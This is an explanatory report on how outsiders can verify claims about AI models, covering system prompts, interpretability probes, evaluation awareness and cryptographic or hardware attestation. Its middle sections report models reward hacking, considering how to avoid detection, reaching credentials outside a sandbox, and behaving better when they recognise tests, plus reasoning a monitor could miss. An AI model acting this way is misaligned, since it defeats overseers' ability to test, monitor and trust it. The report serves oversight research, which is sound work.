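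A reader can compare two dated versions of a system prompt to find the exact sentence that changed, then measure the effect of the change. Suppose a developer removes the line "If a user describes symptoms, suggest seeing a doctor." An outsider could send 100 questions about symptoms to one model snapshot through the API, first with the old prompt and then with the new one. If the model recommended a doctor 90 times with the old prompt and 60 times with the new one, the edit would be the likely reason for the drop.

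It is harder to check that the published prompt is the one in use. An outsider can compare the chatbot's replies with those from the API using the published prompt, but none of the companies that Abraham and Bucknall examined disclosed which snapshot its chatbot was running. A different snapshot, tool or classifier could explain any mismatch. Asking the chatbot to recite its instructions isn't reliable, because a model can misquote them or follow an instruction to keep them private. A company might also publish only part of the prompt, or leave out an edit that lasted a few hours. The published prompt is therefore a bare assertion about the live service, although outsiders can replicate its effect on a given snapshot.

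Chan suggests that developers could eventually use secure hardware to sign a statement that the live prompt matches the published one, which would raise the claim to the fifth grade. This might slow the service down, and he thinks a developer might accept the slowdown only if it knew that others were trying to do the same. Outsiders could then detect the mismatch caused by an unauthorised edit, like the one he describes at xAI, as long as the signed statement covered the whole prompt and someone was checking it.

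## Could developers publish measurements from inside the network?

Developers could publish measurements from inside a network, and Anthropic already does, but outsiders can't repeat them on a closed model. These white-box measurements come from a model's weights or from its activations, the numbers that pass between layers as the model runs. They don't depend on what the model writes. If training has taught a model to leave its intention to cheat out of its chain of thought, its activations may still show signs of that intention.

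### Reading activations

The simplest tool is a probe, a small formula that researchers train to detect one concept. They collect activations from texts with and without the concept, then fit a weight to each activation so that the weighted sum is high when the concept is present and low when it is absent. If a model had only two activations per token, the weights might be 0.8 and 0.6. Activations of 7 and 4 would score 0.8 × 7 + 0.6 × 4 = 8, while activations of 2 and 1 would score 2.2. With a threshold of 5, the probe would detect the concept only in the first case.

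Real models have thousands of activations per token, but the sum still takes far less computation than a forward pass. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect reward hacking (getting a high score by cheating instead of doing the task). The company says the probes are efficient enough to use in real time.

To train a probe, researchers have to know what they are looking for. They can search more widely with a sparse autoencoder. This is a network that rewrites a model's activations as a longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the original activations from that list. Each position in the list is a learned feature. Researchers label a feature, for example as "refusal", based on which texts activate it, and the label may be wrong.

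Finding a concept in the activations doesn't prove that the model uses it. Researchers can test whether it does by steering the model, which means changing its internal state and observing the effect. In the invented model, they could remove the concept from the activations 7 and 4 by subtracting 8 × 0.8 = 6.4 from the first and 8 × 0.6 = 4.8 from the second. That leaves 0.6 and −0.8, which give a probe score of 0. If the model then behaves differently, the concept probably influenced its behaviour, although the change could also have disturbed something else.

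Researchers at Anthropic have also found a way to describe activations in ordinary sentences (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). One copy of the model turns an activation into text, and another copy tries to rebuild the activation from that text. Reinforcement learning rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. The training doesn't explicitly reward readable or true text, but for three Claude models the descriptions became more informative as training went on. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* reports a case in which Claude Mythos Preview cheated on a training task and the descriptions indicated that it was considering how to avoid detection. Such descriptions need at least as much checking as a probe's score, because a fluent sentence may persuade readers more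 easily.

### Signs that a model recognises a test

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026. It is the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5.2, with different safeguards (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The system card includes a white-box measure of evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition that it is being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a LessWrong post by cheema (2026), quotes the method and the results.

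Anthropic started with transcripts of its automated behavioural audits. An investigator with tools for reading activations reviewed each transcript, and a judge then scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 1 meant no sign of the state, and 2 to 5 meant that the evidence was weak or the state was unconnected to anything the model did. A score of 6 or more meant that the readings linked the state to a concrete choice. The share of transcripts scoring 6 or more was 43% for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

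The 43% leaves out transcripts in which the model recognised a test but this made no difference to its choices, because those score below 6. All the audits were tests, so the figure doesn't show how often the model suspects that an ordinary customer is testing it.

cheema complains that the card is unclear about how common evaluation awareness is, and that it gives little or no estimate of how much awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. A model might respond to a suspected test by adding a remark about it, or by refusing a harmful request that it would otherwise have carried out. Either could count as a concrete choice, but only the refusal would make the model look safer than it is.

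This affects how much readers can rely on the other results. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Anthropic tested the model on more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to confine it. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of them, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1. If the newer model recognised more of the scenarios as tests, some of that improvement might not carry over to real work. Anthropic acknowledges that the models' greater suspicion makes their real-world behaviour harder to predict.

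The judge may be another weakness. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique of an earlier card, objects that Anthropic's evaluators come largely from the same model family as the model they evaluate. When they agree, it may be because they share the same assumptions.

### What happens when researchers suppress the signs

Steering can supply some of what Cheema finds missing. In 2025, Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* already had sections on probing and suppressing evaluation awareness. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic repeated its behavioural audits with the signs of awareness suppressed, along with tests of deception, sycophancy and knowledge of biology.

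*Claude Opus 4.6*, by thezvi, quotes Anthropic as reporting that suppressing the model's internal signs that it is being tested modestly increased some kinds of bad behaviour, mainly cooperation with misuse and with harmful system prompts. Anthropic suggests two possible explanations. The model may behave better when it thinks it is being tested, in which case it would cooperate with misuse more often in real use than the audits suggest. Or it may use the artificial feel of a situation to recognise attempts at misuse, and would do so with real users too. thezvi thinks it should not be very hard to find out which is right. One way would be to suppress the same signs on records of real misuse attempts. If the model became more cooperative there too, the second explanation would look more likely.

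Steering results differ between Claude models, so a result for one is a poor guide to the next. The website allthings.how reports that suppression increased deception more in Opus 4.7 than in earlier models. According to a web summary called *Evaluation Awareness*, suppression made Mythos Preview more cooperative with misuse but had little effect on deception. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations largely distinguished tests from real use, but that this awareness had so far affected behaviour only modestly.

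### Why an old probe can fail on a new model

A developer can't assume that last year's probe will work on this year's model, because a new training run may represent the same concept in a different way. Suppose the next version of the two-activation model represents it with the weights 0.6 and −0.8. A strong signal could produce activations of 6 and −8. A new probe would score these as 3.6 + 6.4 = 10, but the old probe would score them as 4.8 − 4.8 = 0. A company that kept using the old probe would report that the concept had disappeared. The old probe might still work after a small update to an existing model, but the company would have to check.

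Another problem with learned features is that the more detailed ones depend on the data used to train the autoencoder, as Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, although there is some evidence that different models share broad concepts. In one case they cite, researchers found a "refusal" feature in a model's activations on chat conversations, but it did not carry over to web text in the same model.

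A feature may also have the wrong label. Lee, Liu and colleagues imagine a translation model that turns "the doctor" into the masculine Spanish "el doctor". If every doctor in the training data is a man and every man is a doctor, researchers can't tell whether a neuron responds to doctors or to men. If it responds to doctors, the model is inferring gender from profession, which would be a bias. Sentences about female doctors and male nurses would let researchers tell which one the neuron responds to.

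Measurements of test recognition can go wrong in the same way. If a developer trains a probe on tidy, artificial tests and untidy real conversations, the probe may learn to detect tidiness. It would then show less test awareness whenever the developer wrote messier tests.

### Making the figure repeatable

The solution is to keep the question and the method the same and retrain the probe for each model. The developer would publish a definition of the concept, labelled examples, the layer it takes activations from, the training procedure and the rule for setting the threshold. At each release, it would run the old and new models through the same procedure.

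Lee, Liu and colleagues argue that an interpretability claim should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. A targeted test could show a falsifiable claim to be wrong. Researchers should find the same mechanism when they repeat the work or make small changes to the input, and the claim should tell them how the model will behave on inputs they haven't tried. They rate four families of methods:

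| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models, which work through concepts that experts have labelled | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention maps, which show which parts of the input a model draws on | No | No | No |
| Probes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

These ratings are judgements, but they suggest a probe is a better basis for a regular disclosure than a learned feature. Concept bottleneck models have had some success in medicine. In one study of knee X-rays, predictions of arthritis improved after experts made corrections. But experts have to choose and label the concepts, which don't transfer easily to other tasks.

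The developer also needs to know how often its method is wrong. Suppose the scoring correctly flags 90% of the transcripts in which test recognition shaped a choice and wrongly flags 10% of the others. If the true share is 32.5%, the reported share is 0.325 × 0.9 + 0.675 × 0.1 = 36%. If the method wrongly flags 20% of the others for the next model, the reported share rises to about 43% even if the true share stays the same. These error rates are invented, but they would account for the whole gap between Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2. The developer can estimate the real rates using cases where it knows the answer, such as transcripts from a model it trained to behave differently whenever it sees signs of a test.

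Another control is to test the method where it should fail. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, recommend running it on random models or on data with scrambled labels. Thomas Heap and colleagues, whom they cite, report that sparse autoencoders can interpret even transformers with random weights, which have learned nothing. Researchers dispute what that result means, but a developer should at least show that its published figure drops on such a model.

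Error bars would show whether a difference could be due to chance. With 300 independent transcripts per model, the 95% range for the gap between 43% and 36% would run from about −1 to 15 points, so there might be no real difference. Transcripts that share a scenario are not independent, which would widen the range. The developer should also retrain the probe several times and report how much the result varies.

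Finally, a causal test would show whether the measured state affects behaviour. The developer would suppress the state and, separately, make an equally large change in a random direction. If both made the model more willing to help with misuse, the cause might be general damage rather than the model no longer recognising that it was being tested. The developer could also predict beforehand how much a particular behaviour would change on a new set of scenarios. A correct prediction would be much stronger evidence than an explanation written afterwards.

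As with other published tests, an evaluator should keep some of the scenarios private. Otherwise later models might train on them and recognise them, which would raise the awareness figure because the test was old.

### When two reviewed studies disagree

Even a published method and full access to a model may not settle what is happening inside it. Lan and colleagues describe two peer-reviewed studies of how neural networks learn group operations, a kind of abstract arithmetic. Bilal Chughtai and colleagues proposed one mechanism in 2023, and Dashiell Stander and colleagues reached a contradictory conclusion in 2024. Wilson Wu and colleagues later found that both studies were partly right, but that their methods differed too much for their results to be compared. The networks in these studies were far simpler than a commercial language model.

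Small choices of method can greatly change the result. In activation patching, for example, researchers run a model on a normal prompt and an altered one, then copy one component's activations from the normal run into the altered run. If this restores much of the normal behaviour, the component probably contributes to it. Lan and colleagues warn that the ranking of components can flip depending on whether researchers measure the change in probabilities or in the raw scores used to calculate them. A reader who sees only the headline result can't tell whether it would hold under the other measure.

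They therefore want researchers to audit interpretability claims continuously. They propose a public platform for replications, failed experiments and criticisms, which experts would gradually turn into guidelines. Software would track which claims depend on which evidence, so that a flaw in one study would raise a warning about others that rely on it.

Lan and colleagues answer the objection that theory hardly matters if steering works by pointing out that someone still has to define "works", and that a benchmark may not resemble real use. They admit that their platform needs active users it does not yet have, and that thorough checks on the largest models could take too much computing. The platform would also do little to check a figure about a closed model, since nobody outside the company could post a replication.

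### DiffusionGemma

Outsiders can repeat such measurements on DiffusionGemma, because Google DeepMind has released the model's weights. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the model's unusual design makes its reasoning harder to follow.

DiffusionGemma starts with a canvas of 256 random tokens and revises the whole canvas at each step, rather than writing one token at a time. It can take up to 48 steps but usually takes 12 to 16. Each step passes on the current tokens, which anyone can read, along with a list of numbers for each position that people can't read directly. The list is an average of the numbers that represent each possible token, weighted by the token's probability. If the model gives "cat" a probability of 70% and "dog" 30%, the list is 0.7 times the numbers for "cat" plus 0.3 times those for "dog". The model can therefore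 keep several possibilities open without showing them in the text.

Opaque serial depth is the longest chain of computation without an interpretable step. Its upper bound here depends on whether people can interpret these lists. If they can't, the bound over 48 steps is 608,016, which is 28.6 times the bound of 21,235 for the corresponding Gemma 4 model, an ordinary transformer. If they can, the bound is 23,571, or 1.1 times Gemma's.

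Engels and colleagues tested this by removing most of the information from the lists, keeping only the eight most probable tokens at each position or only those with a probability above 3%. Neither change made the model worse at a set of coding, mathematics and science benchmarks.

They then checked whether the remaining tokens were interpretable, using 800 prompts from a collection of user conversations. They counted a token as interpretable if it matched or resembled the final token at the same position or up to ten positions away. With the 3% threshold, more than 85% of tokens passed even in the earliest steps. When they kept the eight most probable tokens, many failed in later steps, probably because the first token already had most of the probability and the other seven were noise. The researchers could not rule out that those seven carried hidden reasoning.

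The rule for a match is loose. A token resembles another if it is among that token's 50 nearest neighbours, so with up to 21 positions to compare, about 1,000 different tokens could count as matches. Common words and punctuation would often match by chance. A good control would be to compare the intermediate tokens with the final text of an unrelated answer, and anyone who downloads the model could run this check.

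DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4 also scored similarly on OpenAI's monitorability tests. However, Engels and colleagues had to leave out several of the tests, including the only available one for misbehaviour, because DiffusionGemma never misbehaved in it. DiffusionGemma's answers also ran over many canvases, which it writes in order, as an ordinary model writes its text. Its reasoning within a single canvas might be harder to monitor.

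Some of that reasoning happens out of order. In one test, the model had to say how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800 before giving its reasoning. Its leading answer was first 9. Over the next three steps, it filled in the reasoning further along the canvas and went back to change the answer to 8. In another test, it had to continue a number sequence while replacing certain 3s with the word "Gold". It sometimes wrote the 3, used it to calculate later numbers, and only then replaced it. A monitor that read only the finished text would not see the 3 that the model had used in its calculation.

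The results are reassuring about DiffusionGemma, but they may not hold for every model of its type. Engels and colleagues emphasise that the results depend on how Google designed and trained the model, and that a larger canvas or more reinforcement learning could make a future model less transparent. They also concede that their argument for treating the intermediate steps as interpretable is "not airtight". They work for Google, but outsiders don't have to rely on their account alone. The program that calculates depth is public, and at about the same time, Ali Asaria and colleagues studied the order in which the same model settles on its tokens.

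### What this means for closed models

Outsiders can't do the same with Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's API returns text, not activations, so to the public the 43% is a bare assertion. An evaluator with access to the activations could raise its grade by rerunning the procedure, preferably on transcripts Anthropic hadn't chosen. Help Net Security reports that the UK AI Security Institute, METR and Frontier Design tested the underlying model before release. Behavioural tests alone can't confirm an internal measurement, so developers should state in the card whether outside evaluators could read activations and whether they repeated the measurement.

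Anthropic could also run its whole procedure on an open model and publish the transcripts and scores. It already has some of the material, since Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their training code and trained versions of their tool for several popular open models. Anthropic would need to use a judge that outsiders can run themselves or access under a fixed name.

Suppose Anthropic reported 21% for the open model, give or take 3 points. If outsiders got 20%, they would know the method worked as described on that model. If they got 45%, they would have good reason to doubt the figure for Mythos too. But even a perfect match would not prove the 43% figure for Mythos, because Anthropic might have applied the method differently to its own model, or the method might work less well there. To confirm that figure, outsiders would still need an evaluator with access or a cryptographic proof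 of what Anthropic ran on the hidden weights.

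## Can a developer prove a claim without revealing the model?

A developer can already prove some narrow claims without revealing a model's weights, for example that a particular file produced a particular answer or earned a particular test score. The tools range from publishing a short code, which takes almost no effort, to producing a mathematical proof, which takes dozens of times as long as running the model. With any of these tools, the developer first has to fix exactly which files the claim is about.

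### Committing to a file

A commitment is a hash that a developer publishes now so that outsiders can check later whether a file has changed. Suppose on 1 May a developer publishes the hashes 7f3a for its weights, c21e for its system prompt and 09bd for a private test set (these are invented examples, and real hashes are much longer). In October it shows the test set to an auditor, who hashes the file and gets 09bd. The auditor now knows the questions are the same as in May. If the developer had replaced one X-ray case after seeing the model fail it, the hash would not match.

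A plain hash can reveal the contents of a short file. A competitor who suspected that the system prompt was "You are a radiology assistant" could hash that sentence and check whether the result was c21e. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) describes the usual remedy of adding a random number to the file before hashing it. The developer keeps the number secret until it reveals the file.

One code can also cover a whole training set. The developer builds a Merkle tree by hashing every document, then hashing the resulting codes in pairs, and repeating this until a single code, the root, is left. To show that a document was one of 1,048,576 in the set, the developer reveals the document's code and the 20 other codes needed to recalculate the root, which total 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. Showing that a document was not in the set is harder, and that is often what a copyright holder wants to know.

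Like the hashes that Replicate reports, a commitment doesn't show which file is running. The developer could also commit to three models in May and open only the commitment to the one that did best. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) points out that ordinary changes to a service can break the link that verification relies on. Even an honest provider would therefore need a new commitment each time it changed one of the files.

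### Public logs

Publishing every commitment in a public log makes it harder for a developer to hide spare commitments or backdate them. Websites already depend on such a log, called Certificate Transparency, which records the certificates they use to prove their identity. According to *Right to History* (2026), it now protects billions of certificates.

These logs are append-only, so the operator can add entries but can't remove or alter old ones without being caught. The operator arranges the entries in a Merkle tree and signs the root after each addition. A reader can then ask for a short proof that a particular entry is in the log, or that today's log still contains all of yesterday's entries in the same order. *Right to History* cites a design in which a log of 80 million events needs only 3 KB of proof.

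A developer who wanted to show a regulator a strict system prompt and a hospital a lenient one would have to keep two versions of the log, with different roots. Each version would look consistent on its own, but if the hospital and the regulator compared roots, they would have two contradictory statements signed by the developer. The deception would work if they never compared them, so a log needs outside witnesses who collect and compare the roots. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) describes a logging system for AI decisions that has signed keys but no witnesses, so it presents the system as local evidence, not as a public check.

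Even a well-run log can contain false entries. If a developer records that a hospital was using a certain snapshot on 1 May, the entry proves only that the developer made that statement and hasn't changed it since.

### Running the test on secure hardware

Secure hardware can link the committed file to the running program. A trusted execution environment is a part of a computer that its owner cannot inspect or tamper with. The chip produces an attestation by hashing the program that starts there and signing the hash with a key that nobody can extract.

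*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses this to run a private test on a private model:

1. The secure environment starts from public software, creates an encryption key and attests to both. The developer and the auditor check the attestation.
2. The developer sends the weights, encrypted so that only the secure environment can read them. The auditor sends the test code and questions in the same way.
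3. The environment hashes everything it received, runs the test and signs a statement linking the hashes to the score. The statement goes into a public log.
4. When a customer later uses the model, a secure environment loads the weights only if their hash matches the audited one. It returns each reply with a signed statement linking the prompt, the reply, the model and the score.

The hospital would then know that the model reading its X-rays was the one that received the published score, though neither the hospital nor the auditor had seen the weights. Abraham and Bucknall could not find this chain of custody at any of the nine providers.

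Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro system with Llama 3.1 8B, quantized to 4 bits per weight, and tested it on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. The prototype produced 1.84 tokens a second at a cost of $5.80 per 100,000 tokens. The unquantized model on an ordinary graphics card produced 202 tokens a second at $0.12 per 100,000, so the secure version was about 110 times slower and 48 times more expensive. Most of the difference came from running the model on a general-purpose processor. The secure environment itself roughly doubled the cost.

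The protocol lets a developer audit a quantized model and then serve the full one, but the two can perform differently. On MMLU, a general knowledge test, the quantized model scored 51.4% and the unquantized one 58.9%, partly because the unquantized model could also take longer inputs. The hardware attestation shows that the quantized model was made from the full one, but not that they behave alike.

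Newer chips have removed most of the delay. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured a slowdown of about 1–3% on Nvidia's B200 with well-configured software and 30–40% with standard software. They work for Confidential.ai, a vendor that benefits from a low figure. The largest models need several chips working together, and attestation for these groups of chips is incomplete. According to *The Serialized Bridge* (2026), a customer using a group of B300 chips can verify that the chips are in secure mode but cannot yet get an attestation of the software and routing tables that control the connections between them.

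The outsider also has to trust the maker of the hardware, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to attack such systems. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on several makers' hardware, so that readers can choose which attestation to believe. But an attacker could then steal the weights by breaking into any one of the machines.

### Attested entries in a model card

*Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) applies attestation to the model card. A short program inside Intel's secure environment measures one property, such as the proportion of women in the training data or the accuracy on a test set. It signs the result, which becomes an entry in the card. The program can also attest that a given training procedure produced the model from a given dataset, or that the model gave a particular answer to a particular input.

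The largest model in the trials was a face classifier with 14.7 million weights. Training it inside the secure environment took 644 minutes, and hashing and signing added 1.4 seconds. Signing single answers added proportionally more time. For the smallest model, it took about 40 times as long as producing the answer. Duddu and colleagues cut the added time for that model from 30 milliseconds to less than one by having the hardware attest once to an ordinary signing key, then using that key to sign each answer.

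Outsiders have to trust Intel and the people who certify the datasets and the measuring programs. If someone had carelessly labelled the sex of the people in the photographs, the hardware would sign an incorrect proportion of women.

### How a zero-knowledge proof works

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer show that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the private numbers in it or requiring anyone to trust a chip. The developer first rewrites the calculation as equations that hold only if each step is right.

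Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, give an equation for rounded division. If b is a divided by c, rounded to the nearest whole number, then

2a + c = 2c × b + r, where r is at least 0 and less than 2c.

Dividing 17 by 5 gives 3.4, which rounds to 3. The equation is then 34 + 5 = 10 × 3 + r, so r is 9, which is allowed. Someone who falsely claimed that the answer was 4 would need r to be −1, which is not allowed.

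A language model's reply involves a huge number of such steps. Revealing each one would expose the weights, so the developer encodes the steps in polynomials, commits to those polynomials, and shows that they have the right values at randomly chosen points. This works because two different polynomials rarely agree at a random point. Polynomials of degree at most 1,000 can agree at no more than 1,000 points, so if the point is chosen from 2 billion, a cheating developer has at most a one in two million chance of passing a single check. Random numbers mixed into the proof keep the weights hidden.

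### Proving a test score

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) describes how to prove test results with zkSNARKs, a kind of zero-knowledge proof that is short and quick to check. The developer runs the test as usual and then creates a proof for each answer. Every proof includes the hash of the weights, so a reader can confirm that a single model gave all the answers and count the correct ones. Outsiders do learn roughly what kind of architecture the model has.

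Making one proof with this method took 2,781 seconds and required a 219 GB file for a language model with only 250,000 weights, although checking the proof took under 3 seconds. A test with 500 one-token answers would have taken about 16 days if the developer had made the proofs one after another.

South and colleagues therefore suggest that a provider could answer customers immediately and prove an answer only when someone challenges it. If a provider secretly used a cheaper model for 1% of its answers, 300 random challenges would have a 95% chance of including at least one of those answers, and the provider could not produce a valid proof for it. The method works only if there is a record of the original answers that the provider can't edit, and the provider doesn't know in advance which answers customers will challenge.

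### Proving facts about training

ZkAudit, built by Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, covers training as well. The developer commits to the training examples, proves that each update to the weights followed from those examples, and commits to the final weights. An outsider can then ask a question about the data or the model, and the developer publishes the answer with a proof that it was computed from the same data and weights.

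In one trial, the researchers checked whether any of 1,020 flower photographs used in training resembled a copyright holder's image. The audit cost $108, or about 10 cents per photograph. In another, they checked whether a film recommendation system was ranking an item lower than it should. Estimating the item's position to within 5 percentage points cost $0.42, and to within 1 point cost $10.59. Proving the training of an image classifier cost as little as $282 if the developer accepted up to 1% lower accuracy. These classifiers were versions of MobileNet v2, which has only a few million weights.

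ZkAudit reveals the model's architecture and does not detect harmful examples that someone has planted in the data. If training starts from a public model, as the protocol allows, the proof covers only the data that the developer added, so a copied photograph could still have been in the public model's training data.

Proofs about the training of language models are less developed. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports proving times of 15.7 to 130.6 seconds for models with 125 million to 13 billion weights. Those times are for a challenge of 512 tokens, while developers train leading models on trillions of tokens.

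Replaying part of the training takes less computation. *OVIG* (2026) proposes this for training that a model's owner has outsourced. The two sides first commit to the data, the training rules and the saved copies of the model. A random draw then picks which stretches of training a checker will repeat. If 5% of the stretches were false, repeating 50 would have a 92% chance of uncovering at least one. The checker has to see the data and weights for those stretches, so a closed model would need an auditor with access to them.

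### Language models by late 2026

Proofs for language models improved quickly. According to *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), zkLLM was the first system that could prove the output of a model with 13 billion weights, and a later system, zkPyTorch, took 150 seconds per token for a model with 8 billion. In April 2026, *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) called proofs for models with tens of billions of weights "computationally prohibitive", but that assessment was out of date within months.

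*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves the output of Qwen2.5-32B, a model with about 32 billion weights, on a single graphics card. A proof for 4,096 tokens takes 92.5 seconds and costs 6.4 cents, or about $1.56 per 100,000 tokens. That is about a quarter of what Schnabl and colleagues paid the year before to run a much smaller model on secure hardware. Proving still takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the tokens. The proof covers the whole reply, including the random choice of tokens and the point where it ends, and checking it takes 19 seconds on one processor core.

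Sable is not zero-knowledge, however. Each proof leaks a little information, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would expose a closed model's weights. Sable therefore suits models whose weights are already public.

Solberg also describes FlashProve, a system from Anthropic that does hide the weights. It has handled the largest model of any system covered here, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400.7 billion weights and uses about 16 billion of them for each token. On one Nvidia H100, it processes about 111 tokens a second in stretches of 1,024. But by default, each proof checks only the most probable next token after a stretch of text. It doesn't check the random choice of tokens, and the proof still passes if a provider cuts a reply short. These figures come from the developer of a competing system. Llama 4 Maverick's weights are public, so outsiders learn nothing about Claude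 from the demonstration.

Both systems produce proofs for a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, which avoids the usual rounding differences between runs. In Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B, the most probable token matches the original's 86.3% of the time. The whole-number versions of two newer Qwen models scored within 1.7 points of the originals on a knowledge test and a mathematics test. A developer who wanted to prove what it served would have to test and serve the whole-number version. A separate safety classifier would need its own proof.

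### Checking an answer by recomputing it

If the checker has a copy of the model, much lighter evidence is enough. In *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), the provider records the 128 largest activations in the model's last layer once every 32 tokens and packs them into 258 bytes. The checker runs the finished reply through its own copy and compares the activations. This is much faster than generating the reply, because the model can process all the tokens at once instead of writing them one by one. The record provides evidence about a single reply, which a behavioural fingerprint does not.

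Rounding causes small differences, so the test allows up to 38 of the 128 values to differ substantially. At most 28 differed substantially when the provider and the checker used the same model on different hardware or software, and at least 67 did when the researchers added a hidden system prompt. The method made no errors in trials with models of 8 to 70 billion weights. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) used it to check the work of computers that strangers had contributed to a training project. Checks ran up to 100 times faster than generation, and checking only a random sample could reduce the work further.

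A provider could still cheat by using a small model to write the reply and then running the large model over it once to create the record. Ong and colleagues also expect slight fine-tuning and minor changes to the prompt to be much harder to detect. For a closed model, only a trusted third party with the weights could check the record.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a check that doesn't require a copy of the model. The provider commits to all the activations behind an answer, then reveals the activations and weights along one path through the network. For a model with 7 billion weights, committing took 5.8 milliseconds and checking took 12 milliseconds, whereas a full zkLLM proof took 388 seconds. But each check examines only a small part of the calculation and reveals a few of the weights.

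| System | What it shows | Whom outsiders must trust | Largest model tested (weights) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestable Audits, by Schnabl and colleagues | The audited model earned this score and wrote this reply | The hardware maker | 8 billion |
| Laminator, by Duddu and colleagues | A known program measured this property | The hardware maker, and the certifiers of data and programs | 14.7 million |
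| Score proofs, by South and colleagues | The committed weights gave these answers | Nobody, if the cryptography is sound | 250,000 |
| ZkAudit, by Waiwitlikhit and colleagues | The weights came from this data, and the audit's answer is correct | Nobody, if the cryptography is sound | A few million |
| Sable, by Solberg | The committed model wrote this whole reply | Nobody, if the cryptography is sound | 32 billion |
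| FlashProve, by Anthropic | The hidden model's most probable next token was this one | Nobody, if the cryptography is sound | 400.7 billion |
| TOPLOC, by Ong and colleagues | This model very probably processed this reply | A checker who has the weights | 70 billion |

For a hospital with steady traffic, secure hardware is probably the most practical option, since it adds little delay on a single well-configured chip. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) similarly recommends secure hardware or spot checks for a constant stream of requests, and full zero-knowledge proofs for occasional audits in which the parties will trust only cryptography. The hospital could rely on attestations day to day and ask for a full proof of a single disputed reading.

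### Safety tests that anyone can replay

Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, has proposed combining these tools so that the public could eventually rerun a developer's safety tests. Tang compares AI models unfavourably with operating systems, for which outsiders can often use hashes to confirm that two copies contain the same components. The 2026 proposal has three steps:

1. The developer includes a hash in each snapshot's name and makes the model's outputs repeatable.
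2. It runs the tests for its system card on secure hardware, which records the complete transcripts, hashes the inputs and attests to the run.
3. It places an identical copy of the model in escrow and commits in advance to when the public will get it, for example once public models are at least as capable in every area of risk that the developer tracks.

After the release, anyone could hash the model, rerun the tests and compare the results with the recorded transcripts. A university that had no access to the model at launch could then discover that the developer had left out its worst results. A developer who expected a full check in a few years would have a reason to be careful now. Before the release, zero-knowledge proofs could show that the committed model had produced particular outputs.

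The first two steps are feasible with existing tools, although repeatable outputs slow a service down. The third is much more demanding because the company would have to agree to give away its weights. Someone would also have to decide when public models had caught up, and the company would benefit from arguing that they hadn't. Nobody can recall a released model, so a mistaken decision to release it would be permanent. The hospital would also get its answer long after it had stopped using the model.

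### A correct proof of the wrong test

All of these methods can show that a developer ran a test correctly, but not that the test measured the right thing. South and colleagues concede that a proven result is "only as useful as the evaluation itself". Duddu and colleagues make the same point about training, where their hardware can attest that a developer used a privacy-protecting technique, but not that the code for it was correct.

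OpenAI could in principle have published a valid proof that GPT-5.5 read all 73 of the Seoul X-rays correctly from the images alone. A hospital that checked the proof would have learned that the score was real, but not that a misleading note could change most of those readings.

A developer could also run twenty tests and prove only the best result. If it entered each test in a public log before running it, readers could ask about any that had no reported result. The log would not help if the model recognised the tests and behaved better in them than in ordinary use, because a proof of its answers would still be valid.

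## What stands in the way, and what could remove it?

Developers withhold information about how they build and run their models mainly because disclosing it could help competitors, help someone copy the model, or expose the company to lawsuits and bad press. These are often good reasons to keep training methods private, but much weaker reasons to withhold the name of a model snapshot or a dated change log. Outsiders' access to more than such small facts depends on the law and on what companies agree to show independent experts.

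### Trade secrets

In autumn 2026 the nonprofit evaluator METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that worried METR. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

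METR could still publish its main result as a ratio. Mowshowitz reports it in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* as progress at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. A ratio lets readers learn that progress has probably sped up without revealing to rivals how.

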